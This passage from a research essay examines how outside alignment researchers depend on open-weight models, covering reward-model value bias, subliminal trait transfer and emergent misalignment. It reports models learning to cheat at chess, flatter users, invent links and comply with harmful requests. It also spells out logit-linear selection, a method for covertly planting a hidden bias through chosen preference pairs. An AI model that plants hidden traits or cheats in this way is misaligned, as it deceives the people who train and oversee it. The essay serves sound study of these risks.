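The new labels would replace the original ones, not reproduce them. Suppose the new judge favours short answers more often than GPT-4 did. Without the original version of GPT-4, a researcher can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from the instructions it received. The same problem affects any test that uses a closed model as judge, because old and new scores stop being comparable once the judge changes.

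Open weights avoid this problem at little cost. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3 32B takes up 64 gigabytes and Qwen3-235B about 470, so both fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the larger one takes at least six H100s, but a stored copy keeps the experiment repeatable until someone can afford to run it. Groups that repackage models also keep copies, which adds some protection, although compressed copies may not give exactly the same answers.

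Saving a copy of a model doesn't help if the developer never released the version a researcher needs. When Alibaba launched Qwen3 in 2025, it published base models for several smaller sizes but not for the 32-billion or 235-billion-parameter models. Those are the sizes that Ai2 used to judge Olmo 3's answers and NVIDIA used to build its reward model. Anyone who builds on them has to start from a model that Alibaba has already post-trained.

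Having only Alibaba's finished model limits what a preference experiment can show. To test whether a set of preference pairs makes a model more cautious, a researcher would ideally train the base model on those pairs and compare the result with the original. The finished model may already have some of that caution, and the researcher has no earlier version to measure it against. Olmo 3 is smaller than the largest Qwen3 model, but Ai2 published its base model and every later stage, so it suits this kind of experiment better.

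### Reliance on Chinese developers

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies. The projects described here use them because they are good and because licences such as Apache 2.0 allow developers to train on their output. Even NVIDIA, which has far more computing power than any university, chose DeepSeek to generate mathematics solutions for Ultra.

Those companies could keep their next models private, as most American laboratories already do with their best ones. Open projects would keep the existing weights, but their answer generators and judges would fall further behind each year. A government could also restrict the use of Chinese models, and universities or public agencies might then lose permission to use even copies they had saved.

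Projects have alternatives, though these are lower in quality or less convenient. American and European companies still release weights, including NVIDIA's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's models. NVIDIA's reward model for Ultra shows that a developer can replace Qwen as a judge, though Ultra's size puts that option out of reach for most university groups.

A model can also learn from tasks instead of from a stronger model's answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that experts made for the data company Surge AI, without first training it to imitate example solutions. Training on software tasks raised the SWE-bench Pro V2 score of Nemotron 3.5 Super, the successor to Nemotron 3 Super, from 86.9% to 92.1%. This method doesn't need a stronger model to supply answers, but someone still has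 to pay the experts, and tasks graded with a rubric usually need a judge model.

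## What this dependence means for independent alignment research

Alignment researchers outside the large laboratories mostly study models that someone else built. Their independence depends on whether they can choose their own questions, get the model access those questions require, find out how the developer trained the model, and publish their results freely.

| | Paid interface | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
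|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Only what prompts, outputs and any fine-tuning service can answer | Also how the model works inside and how it responds to new training | Also which training data caused a behaviour |
| Access to the model | Ends when the developer retires it | A permanent copy of the final version | Permanent copies, usually including earlier checkpoints |
| Knowledge of its training | Whatever the developer discloses | Usually partial | Data, code and recipe |
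| Freedom to publish | Contract terms restrict models trained on the output | Licence terms may cover modified weights | Few limits, apart from terms inherited with the data |

The table omits the main attraction of paid interfaces, access to the strongest models. Even a fully open release like Olmo 3 has gaps, because its published preference pairs include answers from Qwen3 models, whose training data is private. Researchers therefore need to know what can pass from an upstream model into their own results.

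### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model can keep some of its base model's values even when researchers control all of its preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Half of the 54 prompts were about the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half were about the worst. Each reward model scored a list of possible one-word answers from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

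For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The gap was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the group with the higher average beats one from the other group about 61% of the time. The difference is clearer among the ten highest-scoring words, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

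Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models give to these words before and after instruction tuning, so it predates the reward models' preference data. They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 contains.

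However, no particular amount of preference data can be relied on to remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and its gap with the other two remained after training on 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. They are designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

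The experiment measured scores for single words on a few dimensions of value. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. It is still an inference that a chatbot trained with a Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Upstream models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed answers that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl. Their mathematical explanation assumes that both models start with the same parameters. Training the student to copy any of the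 teacher's output then moves its parameters partly towards the teacher's, even if that output is unrelated to the trait.

More complex behaviour can pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none containing a man's name. A third student learned from a teacher that cheated at chess, and tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Each student shared its teacher's base model.

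Transfer is usually much weaker when the teacher and student don't share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between an Olmo model and a Qwen model in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer without a shared starting model, using far smaller models and many more runs. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

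A shared starting point seems to matter less in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each word of the student's own text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even after they removed references to bears from the text. The teacher's probabilities still included animal names, and leaving those names out of training sharply reduced the effect.

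Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Small groups often save memory by training only a small set of extra weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, and largely disappeared when they changed the standing instructions that accompany each prompt.

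Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Full training also passed on the preference, but only with far more data. Tang and colleagues saw transfer under full training in a small Pythia model too. The effect therefore occurs without LoRA, but LoRA, the cheap method that small groups rely on, makes it much stronger.

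Preference pairs can carry a hidden bias even if the teacher writes none of the answers. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers choose pairs from an existing dataset by how well a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls", explains the preference:

w = [log p(chosen, with instruction) − log p(rejected, with instruction)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

Suppose the teacher normally gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, a gap of 2. With the instruction, it gives them −38 and −45, a gap of 7, so w, the increase in the gap, is 5. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest w and use them for direct preference optimization. Feng and colleagues found that the bias transferred more strongly with a higher β, which holds the model closer to its original version. A biased judge model might select pairs in a similar way by accident, though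 the researchers did so on purpose.

An open project probably runs the greatest risk when it tunes a model on answers or labels from another version of the same model. Ai2 runs less risk when it uses Qwen3 answers for Olmo 3, because Olmo has its own pretraining. Searching the data for suspicious words would not rule out the problem in either case.

### Why one base model is not enough

Suppose two teams test whether a preference dataset makes reward models favour independence over community by measuring how often each model scores an answer about independence higher. These invented results show what could go wrong.

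| Preference data | Reward model built on Llama | Reward model built on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 64% | 46% |
| Dataset B | 58% | 40% |

A team that trained only Llama on dataset A would report that the data teaches independence, while a team that trained only Gemma on it would report the opposite. In the full table, changing the dataset moves the result by 6 points and changing the base model moves it by 18. With one base model and one dataset, nobody can tell which of them produced the result, a problem statisticians call confounding.

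Measuring a model before and after training helps, but base models can respond differently to the same training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random during reinforcement learning, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A team that tested a new reward model only on Qwen could credit the reward model with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

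The cause remains disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three explanations: the training algorithm may amplify Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code, Qwen may have seen the test questions, or stronger models may benefit more. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of the test, but it doesn't prove that memorization explains the whole gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that results also differed within one model family, between two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model trained on identical answers and identical random rewards.

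The remedy is to repeat the experiment on several model families. With four families, two datasets and three runs of each combination, a team needs 24 runs. The costs below use the earlier estimates for a single run.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | $1,700 | $18,800 |
| Reinforcement learning | $55,200 | $485,000 |

Most research groups could run preference optimization on small models from four families, but reinforcement learning at 70 billion parameters would use nearly all of the largest typical NAIRR award. Testing several families also takes staff time, because each needs its own prompt format and learning rate. The disagreement over LoRA shows how misleading results can be when the learning rate is poorly chosen. Agreement between families is weaker evidence than it looks if their developers trained them on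 output from the same upstream models.

### What borrowed models still allow

Findings from one model family often hold in another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes experiments on a Qwen3 model that were repeated on Llama 3.2 3B with the same prompts, rewards and settings. Llama scored 26.0 on Arena-Hard before training. Training with checkable rewards left its score between 25.0 and 27.2, while training with a reward model raised it to 31.4 with mathematics prompts and 45.9 with chat prompts. As with Qwen, the quality of Llama's open-ended answers depended on both the reward and the prompts. Anyone who uses only Qwen can't know in advance which findings will carry over, but checking a second family takes fairly little compute when the models are small.

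Open weights also allow experiments that ordinary paid interfaces don't. Nief and colleagues switched on trained LoRA weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. This reproduced most of the subliminal effect, so they could locate the effect inside the model as well as observe it in the answers.

Researchers can also save checkpoints of their own training runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They saved checkpoints of open-weight models every five training steps and found that the harmful answers usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance.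 OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they could only try a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

### What published data and checkpoints have revealed

Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3, has about 260,000 pairs. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used it to predict what preference tuning would teach a model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) passed the chosen and rejected answers through a model, used a tool to separate the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and tested which concepts appeared more often in the chosen answers. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models later learned.

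Training on Dolci improved models' general abilities but made them more likely to answer harmful requests. The researchers traced part of the problem to preference pairs in which a harmful request was framed as fiction, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Correcting for these pairs prevented the loss of safety while keeping most of the improvement. The researchers also found fan fiction in the dataset in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Training made models more likely to write such stories, a change that evaluators would be unlikely to test for.

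The method worked less well on other faults. After tuning, models gave more links on sensitive subjects, and most of the links were invented. The corrections only partly reduced this. Models also began to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although an overall test of flattery had shown little change. Goodfire sells the platform that includes these techniques, so independent checks are especially useful.

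*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports one such check on an Olmo checkpoint. Researchers removed the training examples that several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, had identified as causing a behaviour. This often worked worse than removing examples at random. The experiment used instruction tuning, so it doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's results on preference pairs, but it does suggest that finding examples that plausibly cause a behaviour is easier than fixing the behaviour by removing them.

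Goodfire could have run some of these tests with only Dolci and an open-weight model, and it did use several Llama models. Olmo's checkpoints and recipes added a reliable comparison. The researchers could change one part of the process and measure the difference from the official model (Ai2, 2026).

Published pretraining data lets researchers trace a model's abilities back to the documents it first learned from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data and estimated how much each kind influenced the model's answers on four tests. By their estimates, social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. When they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its social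 reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random ones. This result supports a causal link, which the estimates alone could not establish.

Openness also helps researchers find mistakes in the materials they use. PolyPythia is a set of small models that was supposed to include versions with different random starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that these versions did not use different random seeds, so they trained replacements. Without that check, they might have attributed an effect of shared starting weights to something else. Ai2 used random rewards as a similar check on its own work. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not improve the base model, which suggests that the test questions had not leaked into its training data.

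### Whether small models mislead about the strongest ones

Critics of outside research argue that studying small, older models reveals little about the strongest ones. Research on emergent misalignment supports this argument to some extent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models from four families on insecure code. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both repeated runs. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. A group that tested only 8-billion-parameter models would probably have concluded that the effect hardly exists outside OpenAI's models. Holding DeepSeek-V3.1's weights alone at 16 bits per parameter takes at least 17 H100s.

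Small models were more informative when the training data was closer to the behaviour being tested. In a second experiment, all 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Larger models still changed more, and the correlation between size and change rose to 0.90. Each correlation is based on about a dozen models, and a few very large models account for much of the correlation in the first experiment.

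Other effects grow with model size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that misalignment from repeatedly training a model on its own answers rose steadily with size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At the smallest size, misalignment fell slightly. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma over "freedom" and "love" generally widened in larger models. In these cases, tests on small models alone would have understated the problem. Such tests can also overstate a problem, since the smaller Qwen3 models were more likely to comply with harmful requests before the extra training.

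Subliminal learning has appeared in models ranging from Pythia, with 160 million parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the mechanism may change with size or post-training. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano and other post-trained models. The two tests aren't identical, but an explanation that works for Pythia may fail for a larger assistant.

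How researchers build a test model can matter as much as its size. Interpretability researchers often deliberately train a fault into a model to test whether their tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that such a fault became consistently harder to find when researchers generated the training data by a different method. A tool that finds an artificial fault may therefore miss the same fault if it arises in another way.

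A positive result on a small model is therefore good evidence that a problem can occur, but weaker evidence of how common it is in large models. A negative result is also weaker evidence that large models don't have the problem. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-4o, the main closed model in the work on emergent misalignment, dates from 2024.

### Whether laboratories shape the questions outsiders ask

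Laboratories influence research through the access they provide. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, and Nief and colleagues give this as their reason for studying open-weight models instead. Laboratories' terms on training with their models' output also restrict some projects.

Money's influence on what researchers study is harder to show. Laboratories do support outside work, as Meta and several others did for PRISM. A researcher who needs free credits next year might avoid a critical project, but there seems to be no documented case of a laboratory using credits or a grant to change an outsider's research question or suppress a result. This is weak reassurance, because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record. Arena faces a similar suspicion because its customers are the developers it ranks.

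Some critical research needs little help from the laboratories it studies. Christian and colleagues studied models from Meta and Google with support from a university scholarship fund, the charity Wellcome, and public research agencies in Canada, Britain and Spain. Tang and colleagues used computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave and money from Coefficient Giving. But both projects depended on released model weights, so a developer could limit future work by no longer releasing them, even if it had no control over the funding.

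Jobs probably have a stronger effect than credits. Open projects have lost people to industry, as when Microsoft hired senior Ai2 researchers. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he sees many would-be professors feeling pressure to "chase money" in industry, and that he came close to taking such a job himself. His account is evidence about careers, but it doesn't show that people who hope for a laboratory job choose safer questions while they still work outside one. Someone could test this by comparing the topics and conclusions of researchers who later joined a laboratory with those of similar researchers who stayed in universities.
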